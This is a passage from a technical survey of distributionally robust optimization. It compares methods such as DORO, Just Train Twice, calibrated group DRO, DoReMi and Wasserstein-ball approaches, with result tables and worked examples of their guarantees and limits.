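3 × the DORO risk and (3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε)).

The second term can be large. In their version of CelebA, the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and they suspect that about 0.5% of the data is noise. With these values, the term is about 27σ, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Small groups also create a more basic problem, because discarding the top 1% of losses could remove every member of a group that makes up 0.8% of the data.

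In the experiments, DORO did improve on ordinary DRO. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

The gains vary a lot. On COMPAS, the better DORO method beat ERM by only 0.4 points, and on CelebA the chi-squared version's gain of 0.6 points over ordinary DRO was well within the margin of error. That version's average accuracy on CelebA was 82.2%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary DRO and 95.0% for ERM. These CelebA figures come from a smaller network and 16 overlapping groups, so they are not comparable with the four-group results given earlier.

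DORO reduced the instability in training but did not remove it. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 points to 16.8, still about twice ERM's 8.6. Outliers may therefore explain only part of the instability.

The best settings were also far from those the theory requires. On CelebA, DORO's worst-group accuracy peaked at α = 0.25, about 30 times the smallest group's share. At that setting, the CVaR bound covers only groups with at least a quarter of the data. Zhai and colleagues chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. They also tried choosing the model with the lowest CVaR or DORO risk, but found neither rule satisfactory and left the problem of selecting models without group labels open.

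### Inferring groups from errors

*Just Train Twice* identifies a neglected group by its high losses before the main training run. It first trains a heavily regularised model with ERM, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. If the first model relies on the background, its errors should include many of the waterbirds on land.

An earlier result gives an idea of how well this might work. With a strong ℓ2 penalty, the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had 97.6% average training accuracy on Waterbirds but only 35.7% on the worst group. It made about 115 errors in total. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, 36 of those errors came from its 56 images, so 1.2% of the data would account for almost a third of the errors.

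*Just Train Twice* must regularise its first model, because a network that fits all its training data makes no training errors from which to infer a group. The first model must classify most examples correctly without memorising the exceptions. The method needs no group labels for the training examples, but it uses a group-labelled validation set to choose its settings. It also can't distinguish a waterbird on land from a mislabelled landbird if the first model misclassifies both.

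### Changing only the inputs

Another approach restricts the adversary so that it can't single out label errors. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) allows the adversary to change how common each kind of input is, but not the distribution of labels for a given input. For instance, the adversary could make photographs of ducks more common, but not the mislabelled ones in particular.

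Let c(x) = E_P[ℓ | x] be the model's expected loss on input x, averaged over the labels that x might receive. With a cap of 1/α on the weights, the worst-case risk is the CVaR of c(x):

inf_η { η + (1/α) E_P[(c(x) − η)₊] }.

Suppose a classifier always predicts the correct label, but annotators mislabel every kind of input 10% of the time. With the 0-1 loss and α = 0.1, ordinary CVaR is 1 because the worst tenth of the examples are all mislabelled. The covariate-only worst case is only 0.1, because the expected loss is 0.1 on every input.

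This objective is an upper bound on the risk of any group with a share of at least α, if the labels for a given input have the same distribution inside the group as outside it. It is never higher than ordinary CVaR. If the input determines the label exactly, c(x) is the loss and the two objectives are equal, so the restriction helps only when labels are noisy or uncertain.

The condition on labels can fail when an unmeasured factor differs between groups. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime, where income or location may affect the outcome and also vary with race. Their extension assumes that knowing the missing factor would change the expected loss by at most δ, so a group's risk exceeds the covariate-only bound by at most δ.

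Estimating c(x) is difficult because most datasets contain each input only once. If annotators can label the same input repeatedly, c(x) can be estimated by averaging the losses. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes gradually between similar inputs, and they limit how much the adversary's weights can differ between nearby inputs. A high loss surrounded by low ones then has little effect. The method reduces to ERM if the weights can't vary at all and becomes example-level DRO if they can vary without limit.

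One drawback of the method is its slow convergence guarantee. At best, the estimation error in the main theorem shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input features. With ten features, halving the error would take 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as much data. The computation also uses a variable for every pair of training examples, or 23 million variables for Waterbirds. For photographs, the method would also need a measure of distance that places similar scenes close together, which pixel values do not provide.

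Duchi and colleagues illustrate the method with a regression line through the origin. For 85% of the points, x lies between 0 and 1 and y equals x plus random noise. For the other 15%, x lies between −1 and 0 and y equals −x exactly. ERM gives a slope of about 1, with an average error of 0.80 on the large group and 1 on the small one. Example-level DRO mostly emphasises noisy points in the large group, whose errors no slope can remove. The covariate-only adversary emphasises the small group, where a lower slope would reduce the error. A slope of about 0.63 gives both groups an average error of about 0.82.

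In simulations with one to ten features, the covariate-only method did substantially better than ERM and example-level DRO on the hardest 5% of inputs with as few as 500 training examples. With 50 features, it needed more than 1,000 examples to do so. The method therefore learned much faster than the theorem guarantees, but the simulated data were designed to have exactly the structure it assumes. Duchi and colleagues also report that it typically improved performance on unseen subpopulations in three real tasks, which were predicting word similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

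### Simple reweighting rules

The adversary in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* can use both the input and the label to weight examples, but it must follow a simple rule, such as one based on whether the background is water, so it cannot single out randomly mislabelled images.

The method defines simplicity relative to a probability distribution π over reweighting functions, fixed before seeing the data. The adversary may choose any distribution whose KL divergence from π is at most γ, and it reweights the examples by the average function under that distribution. A small γ permits only functions that need few extra bits to describe, which gives the method its name. In practice, the adversary is a small model that takes the example's label and the main network's last-layer features and returns a weight w between 0 and 1. It maximises the average of w(ℓ − η) minus a penalty on its complexity.

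With no limit on complexity, the best choice is w = 1 where the loss exceeds η and w = 0 elsewhere, which gives CVaR. With the limit, the worst-case risk is

inf_η sup_w { η + (1/α) E_P[w(ℓ − η)] }.

This is still an upper bound on R_g for any group g that has a share of at least α and that a permitted rule can pick out. The adversary can reach at least R_g for any η if it may set w either to 1 on g and 0 elsewhere, or to 0 everywhere. When η ≤ R_g, the first choice gives η + (p_g/α)(R_g − η), which is at least R_g because p_g ≥ α. When η > R_g, the second choice gives η, which is larger than R_g.

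*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also proves that a smaller γ reduces the error in estimating this worst case from a sample. But the error bound grows with the number of parameters in the main model, so it is too large to be useful for a ResNet50 with over 20 million parameters trained on a few thousand images. The evidence for the method on neural networks is therefore experimental. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. One of the two bitrate-constrained versions penalises complexity with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the adversary can retain about each example, and the other uses an ℓ2 penalty.

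| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | No | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Bitrate-constrained, bottleneck | No | 86.3 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| Bitrate-constrained, ℓ2 | No | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

The method in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* had worst-group accuracy about 5 points below group DRO's on Waterbirds and 7.5 points below on CelebA, although the paper's abstract says it matches group DRO. The better of its two versions closed about 70% of the gap between CVaR and group DRO on the image datasets and almost 90% on CivilComments. Just Train Twice did slightly better on all three, so the more elaborate adversary brought no advantage with the original labels.

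When the training labels of Waterbirds and CelebA contained random errors, the bitrate-constrained method had much higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice or CVaR. On a synthetic dataset, Just Train Twice put most of its extra weight on mislabelled points, which the resulting model memorised. A sparse linear adversary gave more weight to the true minority.

Another test compared the 10% of training images that each method weighted most heavily. On both image datasets, the bitrate-constrained method's top 10% had a larger proportion of minority-group images than CVaR's or Just Train Twice's. Weakening the constraint brought the results close to CVaR's, which suggests that the constraint caused the difference. However, the method's settings are tuned on group-labelled validation data, although a merely balanced validation set gave decent results on some datasets.

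### Proxy attributes

Group labels may exist but describe the wrong attribute. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by giving group DRO a correlated attribute and four distractors instead of gender. These five attributes and hair colour define 2⁶ = 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO therefore retained about 84% of its improvement over ERM despite the imperfect groups.

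A good proxy creates at least one group in which the neglected examples are common, and a simple inequality helps to explain why this works. Suppose a fraction s of a labelled group h consists of blond men. Since losses are non-negative, the group's risk R_h is at least s times the risk of the blond men in it, so their risk is at most R_h/s. If they make up 80% of the group, reducing its risk to 0.1 ensures that theirs is at most 0.125. If the only groups are hair colours, blond men are just 5.7% of the blond group, and the same group risk ensures only that theirs is at most 1.75.

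### Groups that mix the wrong examples

Group DRO can lose almost all its benefit when the groups combine examples that need different weights. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) call such a division an imperfect partition in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. Their example has two groups of equal size, with a spurious attribute S and a label Y that are each 0 or 1.

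| | Probability that Y = 1 when S = 0 | Probability that Y = 1 when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the two values of S are equally common in each group. If the adversary gives group 2 a weight of q, the first probability becomes (1 − q)/2 and the second becomes 1 − q/2. They differ by one half for every q, so reweighting the groups leaves S equally useful for predicting Y. Removing the correlation would require giving different weights to examples in the same group.

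Zhou and colleagues then divided CelebA into two deliberately unhelpful groups. They put all 1,387 blond men in a group of 51,523 images, most of them of dark-haired women. Even with all the weight on this group, blond men make up only 2.7% of the adversary's distribution, compared with 0.9% of the training set. With the usual four groups, the adversary could raise their share to 100%.

They built a similar partition of MultiNLI and also used a dataset of 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The clean partition of the tweets had 16 groups, one for each combination of label and English dialect, while the imperfect partition grouped tweets by dialect alone. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, always measured on the clean groups, with very small groups merged for the tweets.

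| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, clean | Group DRO, imperfect | Group-conditional DRO, imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Tweets | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |

With the imperfect groups, group DRO was no better than ERM on MultiNLI and barely better on CelebA and the tweets. The CelebA and MultiNLI partitions are deliberately adversarial, so they show how group DRO can fail but not how often it does. The tweets are a more realistic case, since someone who knows the dialects might well group the tweets by dialect without also dividing them by label. By contrast, none of Sagawa and colleagues' 64 groups mixed blond and dark-haired people.

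The last column shows group-conditional DRO, the remedy Zhou and colleagues propose. The adversary reweights the groups as before but can also give extra weight to the highest-loss examples inside each group. In larger groups, a smaller fraction of the examples receives this extra weight. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy on CelebA, but average accuracy fell from ERM's 95.9% to 89.3%. On the tweets, average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 72.0%. Reweighting single examples also reintroduces the danger from label errors, which these experiments did not test separately.

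Automatic clustering did not produce useful groups for ordinary group DRO. Zhou and colleagues divided the tweets into eight clusters by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, numerical representations of their meaning. Worst-group accuracy was 32.8% with group DRO, slightly below ERM's 34.3%. Group-conditional DRO reached 45.1%, but its average accuracy was nine percentage points lower than ERM's and its results varied widely between runs. Clusters based on meaning do not necessarily separate dialects or labels. Choosing the settings also still required validation examples with clean group labels.

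## What if some groups are harder than others?

Group DRO compares raw losses, so a group that no model can predict well may determine which model is chosen. That model can have large losses on other groups in exchange for a tiny improvement on the hard one. The usual remedy is to subtract an estimate of the loss achievable on each group from that group's loss before taking the maximum. Researchers have applied this idea to language models since 2019, but some of the later methods are designed to improve average performance and offer no guarantee for the worst group.

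### When the hardest group decides

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. In group A, the less likely label is correct 29% of the time, and nothing in the input reveals when. The best possible model gives the two labels probabilities of 71% and 29%, and its average loss is −0.71 log 0.71 − 0.29 log 0.29, or about 0.60. In group B, the less likely label is correct only 2% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 0.10. These are the groups' irreducible losses, the lowest average losses any model can achieve on them.

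| | Floor | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Risk on B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Largest risk | | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Largest excess over the floor | | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Group DRO selects model 1, even though its risk is only 0.01 lower than the other model's on A and is 0.45 higher on B. The risk on A can't fall below 0.60, so neither can the largest risk, and reducing B's risk further doesn't improve the objective. If we instead compare each group's risk with its floor, the lowest risk achievable on that group, we choose the other model.

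*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) describes what could happen if one group's images come from bad cameras. That group's loss will stay above the others' however the model is trained. Group DRO then amounts to training for that group alone, and the model may end up performing as badly on the other groups as it does on that one.

### Excess loss and regret

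Let b_g be a baseline for group g. The model's excess loss on the group is R_g(θ) − b_g, and calibrated DRO, as Słowik and Bottou call it, minimises the largest excess:

min_θ max_g {R_g(θ) − b_g}.

One natural baseline is b_g = min_θ′ R_g(θ′), the lowest risk that the same kind of model can achieve when it is chosen for group g alone. The excess over this baseline is called the regret. The baseline may be higher than the irreducible loss because a linear model, for example, may be unable to represent the best predictor for the group.

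Minimising the largest regret gives a different guarantee from group DRO. Take any mixture Q of the groups, with weights q_g. No model can have a risk below b_g on group g, so even the best model for Q has a risk of at least Σ_g q_g b_g. It follows that

R_Q(θ) − min_θ′ R_Q(θ′) ≤ Σ_g q_g (R_g(θ) − b_g) ≤ max_g {R_g(θ) − b_g}.

The model's risk on any mixture therefore exceeds that of the best model for that mixture by at most the largest regret. The same argument works with the floors as baselines, so model 2 is never more than 0.05 worse than the best model for the test mixture. Its risk may still be high, and would be 0.63 if every test case came from A.

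For regression, Słowik and Bottou mention a 2015 method by Meinshausen and Bühlmann that uses the variance of the quantity being predicted as the baseline. It maximises the smallest amount of variance that the model explains in any group. The C/√n_g adjustment described earlier also fits the formula, with b_g = −C/√n_g, but it corrects for overfitting to small groups, not for differences in difficulty.

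### Estimating the baseline

The direct method is to train a separate model for each group and measure its loss on held-out data. A small group may have too few examples for this. Słowik and Bottou suggest adding examples from the other groups at a lower weight, and choosing that weight by validation on the small group. The method takes a lot of computation because each group needs its own training and tuning.

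A baseline that is too high hides a neglected group. Suppose B has so few examples that its separate model only reaches a loss of 0.58. The shortage of data then makes B look inherently hard. Model 1's excess loss on B appears to be 0.02, and calibrated DRO selects model 1 again. A baseline that is too low causes the opposite problem. If each separate network memorises its group and we use its training loss, every baseline is close to zero and the objective essentially compares raw losses again.

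Rough estimates of the baselines can still be good enough. If B's baseline is correct, any estimate for A above 0.13 still selects model 2, and if A's baseline is correct, any estimate for B below 0.57 does too. Adding the same error to every baseline doesn't change which model is selected, because it changes every model's largest excess by the same amount.

The separate models also show whether DRO is worth trying. If the model trained for one group performs unacceptably on that group, a shared model of the same kind can't do better. Słowik and Bottou advise first finding the cause, such as insufficient data or an unsuitable model.

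Słowik and Bottou also prove that, with suitable baselines, even the ERM solution is a local solution of calibrated DRO. The proof applies to any local minimum θ̂ of a weighted average of the group risks, which includes the ERM solution. Set b_g = R_g(θ̂), so that the largest excess at θ̂ is zero. A nearby model with a negative largest excess would have a lower risk on every group, and so a lower weighted average, which is impossible because θ̂ is a local minimum. They conclude that choosing the baselines amounts to saying which results for the groups are acceptable, and that people may well disagree about this.

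### Equal risk is a different goal

Some fairness criteria require equal performance across groups. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define risk parity as equal expected loss for every value of a protected attribute, such as race. They describe group DRO as ultimately aiming for uniform risk, but it only minimises the largest group risk.

The two goals often lead to similar models when groups compete for the same parameters, because training can lower the largest risk by giving up some performance on the group with lower risk. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a linear classifier. ERM correctly classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while DRO correctly classifies 83% and 82%. DRO improves average accuracy only if the minority makes up more than about 37% of the population.

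When the floors differ, requiring equal risks can be wasteful. A model with a risk of 0.64 on both A and B satisfies risk parity but is worse than model 2 on both groups. Any model with equal risks must have a risk of at least 0.60 on B, six times the lowest achievable level. Group DRO never rewards raising B's risk for its own sake, but it doesn't penalise doing so until B becomes the worst group.

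Liu, Tang and colleagues discuss Variance REx, which penalises inequality between groups by adding a multiple of the variance of the group risks to the loss. With equal group weights, model 1 has a mean risk of 0.61 and a variance of 0.0001, while model 2 has a mean risk of 0.39 and a variance of 0.0576. If the variance is multiplied by more than about 3.8, the method selects model 1 despite its higher mean risk.

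Liu, Tang and colleagues note that worst-group accuracy often remains below average accuracy, and suggest that training has not fully achieved parity at convergence. They are right about the lack of parity, but it doesn't show that group DRO has failed to minimise the largest risk. If the lowest achievable risk is higher for some groups than for others, a gap can remain even at the optimum.

### Topics in language modelling

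The problem is severe in language modelling because some kinds of text are much less predictable than others. In 2019, Oren and colleagues used ten topics as groups, which they found by applying latent Dirichlet allocation to the words in the training sentences. The adversary could raise a topic's share to at most 1/α times its share in the training data, so the objective is CVaR over topics instead of single sentences.

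For a sentence x from topic z, they replaced the usual loss, −log p_θ(x), with

log p(x | z) − log p_θ(x),

where p(x | z) is the true probability of the sentence within its topic. Averaged over the topic, this is the KL divergence of the topic's distribution from the model's. The baseline is the topic's entropy, H_z, which is the average loss of a perfect model of that topic.

Without a baseline, minimising the worst-case loss favours topics with high entropy. Suppose the topics share no sentences, the model can represent each one perfectly, and the adversary may choose any mixture. The model has to divide its probability among the topics. If topic z has entropy H_z and gets a share w_z, its average loss is H_z − log w_z. Minimising the largest loss makes these losses equal, so w_z is proportional to e^{H_z}. If the entropy of news sentences is 10 nats higher than that of reviews, news gets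 about 22,000 times as much probability. Subtracting the baseline H_z from each loss leaves −log w_z, and minimising the largest of these gives every topic an equal share.

Nobody knows the true entropies, so Oren and colleagues estimated them by fitting each topic with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Such a simple model overestimates entropy, but this does no harm if the overestimate is the same for every topic. If it is one unit larger for news than for reviews, the simple case above makes the probability of news relative to reviews too small by a factor of e.

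The main experiment kept 500,000 Yelp review sentences in the training set and added increasing amounts of newswire. When reviews made up 10% of the data, there were 4.5 million newswire sentences. Compared with ordinary training, the topic method lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on held-out reviews and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which appeared nowhere in the training data. The worst-case guarantee does not cover the hotel reviews, because they are not a mixture of the training topics.

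Without topics, the adversary could choose any sentences, and at α = 0.2 perplexity rose above 80 because the adversary emphasised garbled sentences unlike any real test data. With topics but the baseline removed, the model concentrated almost entirely on newswire and did worse on reviews as the share of reviews fell.

Small values of α made training unstable, so Oren and colleagues never set it below 0.2. When reviews were 10% of the data, the adversary could therefore raise them to only 50%, and the training objective did not cover a test set made up entirely of reviews. The cautious setting also raised perplexity by about 2 points when all the training data were reviews.

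### Choosing the mixture of pretraining data

In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues used excess loss to decide how much of each kind of text to include in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. A group is a source of text, such as Wikipedia, books or web pages. The method trains three models:

1. A small reference model, trained on the original mixture, provides the baselines.
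2. A small proxy model trains with group DRO while the adversary adjusts the weights of the sources according to the proxy's excess loss over the reference model.
3. The full-sized model trains in the ordinary way on data sampled according to the average of those weights.

Xie and colleagues used proxy models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, the new mixture raised average accuracy on downstream tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture. The model reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps, and its perplexity improved on every source, including those with reduced weight.

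Here the worst-case objective is only a means of choosing data. The small model trained against the adversary is thrown away, and the large final model minimises an average loss, so it isn't guaranteed to make the largest excess loss as low as possible. The small reference model is also an imperfect baseline. If a large model could learn much more from a source than a small one can, both small models do badly on it, the excess is low, and the source may get too little weight.

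Later evidence is less favourable to this kind of method. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing data mixtures, including DoReMi, on small language models. None consistently achieved lower average test perplexity than sampling equally from every group.

### Preferences that differ between people

After pretraining, developers often tune a language model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to this step, using groups of people. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the judgements without a separate reward model. The adversary sets the weight on each group's judgements, giving more to groups with higher cumulative loss.

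Robust tuning of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on survey answers grouped by country improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups, compared with non-robust training. Unlike DoReMi, this method aims to improve the worst group in the final model.

Raw preference losses also have floors, because people within a group disagree. The lowest achievable logistic loss is 0.61 for a group that splits 70 to 30 on every comparison, and 0.20 for one that splits 95 to 5. A maximum over raw losses may therefore select the group whose members disagree most, even if the model already predicts that group's judgements as well as possible.

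Other methods don't need known groups. Sahu and Wells describe a 2024 approach that infers several reward models from the comparisons, then looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable one. Their own method, which uses the balls around preference data mentioned earlier, doesn't need groups of people either. They report that it did better than earlier robust and non-robust methods on preference mixtures absent from training.

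They also prove that, for linear rewards and a simple class of policies with d parameters, the squared error of the estimated parameters shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Earlier bounds for robust preference training shrank in proportion to √(d/n). With 100 times as much data, the new bound falls to a hundredth of its previous value and the older one to a tenth. This result concerns how efficiently the method learns and doesn't bound the loss for any particular group of people.

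### Difficulty groups in reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by their current difficulty for the model, measured by pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. A running estimate of pass@8 places each problem in one of ten bins, from below 10% to above 90%, and problems move between bins as the model improves.

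They tested two methods separately. In the first, an adversary sets the weight of each bin in the training update, using a smoothed average of the bin's loss. In the second, a controller sets how many answers, or rollouts, the model generates for each problem in a bin. The number can range from 2 to 12, but the average must stay at 4, the number the baseline uses for every problem.

The second method uses more rollouts where the training signal is noisy, because extra rollouts are most useful there. If v_g is the variance from a single rollout in bin g and n_g is the number of rollouts per problem, the noise in the bin's contribution is roughly v_g/n_g. For a fixed average number of rollouts, the total noise is lowest when n_g is proportional to √v_g. Suppose two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, and the average is 4 rollouts per problem. The best allocation is 2 and 6 rollouts,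 which gives an average noise of 1.00, compared with 1.25 when both bins get 4.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 base model on about 14,100 problems. The table gives pass@8 (in percent) on the test benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Parameters | Baseline | Reweighting the bins | Allocating rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
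| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The paper's reported gains of 9% to 13% are relative. In absolute terms, pass@8 rose by 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. Taking the best checkpoint also tends to inflate results compared with stopping training at a point fixed in advance.

These results measure average performance. The evidence on the worst group comes from a small additional study of the reweighting method on MATH, a set of competition problems. In that group, the model solved 33.9% of problems on a single attempt with the baseline, 37.7% with a simpler version of group DRO, and 39.6% with the reweighting method.

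The main experiments lack the kind of worst-case guarantee that group DRO provides, partly because the groups are not fixed. A problem leaves the lowest bin once the model starts to solve it. Problems in that bin have a pass@8 below 10%, which means a less than 1.3% chance of success per attempt. The bin's error rate will therefore be close to 100% by definition while any problems remain in it, however much the model improves.

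The losses the adversary receives are also a poor measure of difficulty. The baseline method rescales the rewards for each problem's answers so that they average zero. If the model being updated is still the one that produced the answers, the average loss on any problem, easy or hard, is zero apart from a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The adversary's step size is small enough that a bin whose smoothed loss is one unit higher gets only about 1.9 times the weight. Early in training, the adversary gave more weight to bins with higher pass rates than the typical training problem, whereas an adversary maximising the error rate would have favoured the bin with the lowest pass rate.

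The rollout controller departs further from DRO. Its stated objective is to reduce the loss, so it helps the learner, although Panaganti and colleagues call it an adversary. They estimate that it lowered the standard error of the training signal by 23% to 37% compared with giving every problem four rollouts.

The paper's claim that over 80% of the 4-billion-parameter model's rollout budget went to bins with less than 20% of the data is harder to accept. With at most 12 rollouts per problem and an average of 4, a fifth of the problems can receive no more than 60% of all rollouts. The 80% may refer to rollouts per problem, rescaled to sum to one across bins, which would not be a share of the total computation. By the paper's definition, these bins also contain problems with a pass@8 of at least 50%, so the extra rollouts went to problems the model could often solve within eight attempts.

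## What if the shift is not a change in group proportions?

Group DRO bounds the risk only on mixtures of the training groups. If the examples inside a group change or a new group appears, the model's risk can exceed the largest group risk. Wasserstein balls let the adversary move probability to new examples, which extends the guarantee to examples near the training data, and two methods from 2025 put such a ball around each group. All of these sets give little protection against a distant new group. They also don't solve the problem of changes in how labels depend on inputs, which were the main change in 80% of the cases in one study of tabular data.

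### Three ways to leave the mixture set

Suppose the waterbirds on land in a training set are half ducks and half gulls, and every photograph shows them by day. The group-shift assumption can then fail in three ways:

- The distribution inside the group changes but keeps its support, the set of cases it can produce. For example, gulls rise from 50% of the group to 90%.
- An existing group starts to include examples outside its support, such as gulls on land at night.
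- A whole new group appears, such as waterbirds on city rooftops.

Some protection is still possible against the extra gulls. If the model's loss is 0.1 on ducks and 0.5 on gulls, the group's risk is 0.3 in training and 0.46 after the change. Group DRO's bound fails if 0.3 was the largest group risk. But the density ratio inside the group is at most 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and losses are non-negative, so the new risk can't exceed 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. CVaR inside the group, with a cap of 1.8 on the weights, gives exactly 0.46. Treating ducks and gulls as separate groups would also restore the guarantee.

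Reweighting cannot produce the night-time gulls or the rooftop birds. In practice, the two cases differ in how far the new photographs are from the old ones. The table shows when each worst case is still an upper bound on the risk.

| Change | Largest group risk | KL or chi-squared ball | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| More waterbirds on land | Always | If the radius is large enough | If the radius is large enough |
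| More gulls among them | Not in general | If the radius is large enough | If the radius is large enough |
| Gulls on land at night | Not in general | Not in general | If they are close enough to the training data |
| Waterbirds on rooftops | Not in general | Not in general | Only with a large radius or a small share of rooftops |

### Moving probability to new cases

A Wasserstein ball measures a shift by the cost of turning one distribution into the other. The user chooses a cost c(z, z′) for moving one unit of probability from example z to example z′, usually a distance between them. A transport plan γ is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z has distribution P and z′ has distribution Q. It specifies how much probability goes from each place to each other place. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average cost under the cheapest plan:

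W₁(P, Q) = inf_γ E_γ[c(z, z′)].

Moving all the mass a distance of 0.1 costs 0.1, and so does moving 1% of it a distance of 10.

The destination z′ doesn't have to be a training example. If P always produces 0 and Q always produces 0.01, their Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Their KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, as they would be if Q always produced 1,000, because an f-divergence doesn't depend on how far apart two cases are.

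Including new cases raises the problem of the unseen group C, where nothing in the data limited the loss. A Wasserstein bound needs an assumption to provide that limit. Suppose the loss is K-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most K per unit of distance between examples. For any transport plan,

R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ) = E_γ[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)] ≤ K E_γ[c(z, z′)].

Taking the cheapest plan gives, for every Q in a ball of radius ρ,

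R_Q(θ) ≤ R_P(θ) + Kρ.

The same argument works with P̂ₙ at the centre, so the bound is the training risk plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant K. If the training risk is 0.2, K is 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, the bound is 0.25.

A Wasserstein ball around the training sample can contain a continuous P, which a KL or chi-squared ball cannot. But Liu and colleagues explain that the radius needed to contain P with a given confidence shrinks slowly with the sample size n, like n^(−1/d) when the data have d > 2 dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data.

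### How far the bound reaches

Suppose the rooftop photographs are all at least 10 away from the training data. A ball of radius 0.1 then includes only distributions with at most 1% of their mass on rooftops. To include a distribution with half its mass on rooftops at a distance of exactly 10, the ball would need a radius of 5, and the bound in the example would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.7. That bound is too loose to be useful, because a model that gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69 on every photograph.

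The bound also depends on K, which can be very large for a deep network. The 0-1 loss has no finite K when inputs are continuous, because a tiny change in the input can cross the decision boundary and change the loss from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore applies to a smoother training loss, and bounding the error rate takes a further step.

The choice of distance matters just as much. If the distance compares pixels, shifting a detailed photograph sideways can be a larger change than painting out a small bird, although only removing the bird affects the label. A change that people find trivial may therefore take an image far from the training data, as measured by the chosen distance.

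### Combining movement with reweighting

An uncertainty set that limits how far data points move must be large to include a change in group frequencies. If photographs of ducks and gulls are 5 units apart, raising gulls from 50% to 90% means moving 40% of the mass 5 units, a transport distance of 2. A ball of radius 2 also includes distributions in which every photograph has moved 2 units in any direction. Some uncertainty sets therefore combine movement with reweighting.

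Liu and colleagues let the adversary change the training sample P̂ₙ in two steps. It first moves the sample by at most a distance s to reach some distribution Q′, then reweights Q′ to reach Q at a divergence of at most ρ. The divergence is KL with its arguments reversed, which would exclude every continuous distribution without the first step. Spreading the sample out slightly allows continuous distributions. It also exposes a model that has memorised the training examples and is wrong everywhere else, because even the smallest movement raises its worst-case loss.

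One version of their set measures movement by the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which is at most s if all but a fraction s of the mass can move by no more than s. They prove that the chance of any decision's true expected loss exceeding its predicted worst case is then at most

(8/s)^C e^{−ρn},

where C is the number of balls of radius s/2 needed to cover the space of outcomes. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and s and ρ are both 0.1, then C is 10 and about 470 examples bring this chance below 5%. If outcomes lie in a unit square, C is at least 154 and the formula requires nearly 6,800 examples. The result places no limit on the complexity of the model, but the required sample grows rapidly with the dimension of the data. It also assumes that future data come from the same P as the sample, so it deals with sampling error, not with a new group.

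The Sinkhorn distance combines the two ideas in a single formula. Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define a general version as

inf_γ { E_γ[c(z, z′)] + κ D_f(γ‖P ⊗ ν) }.

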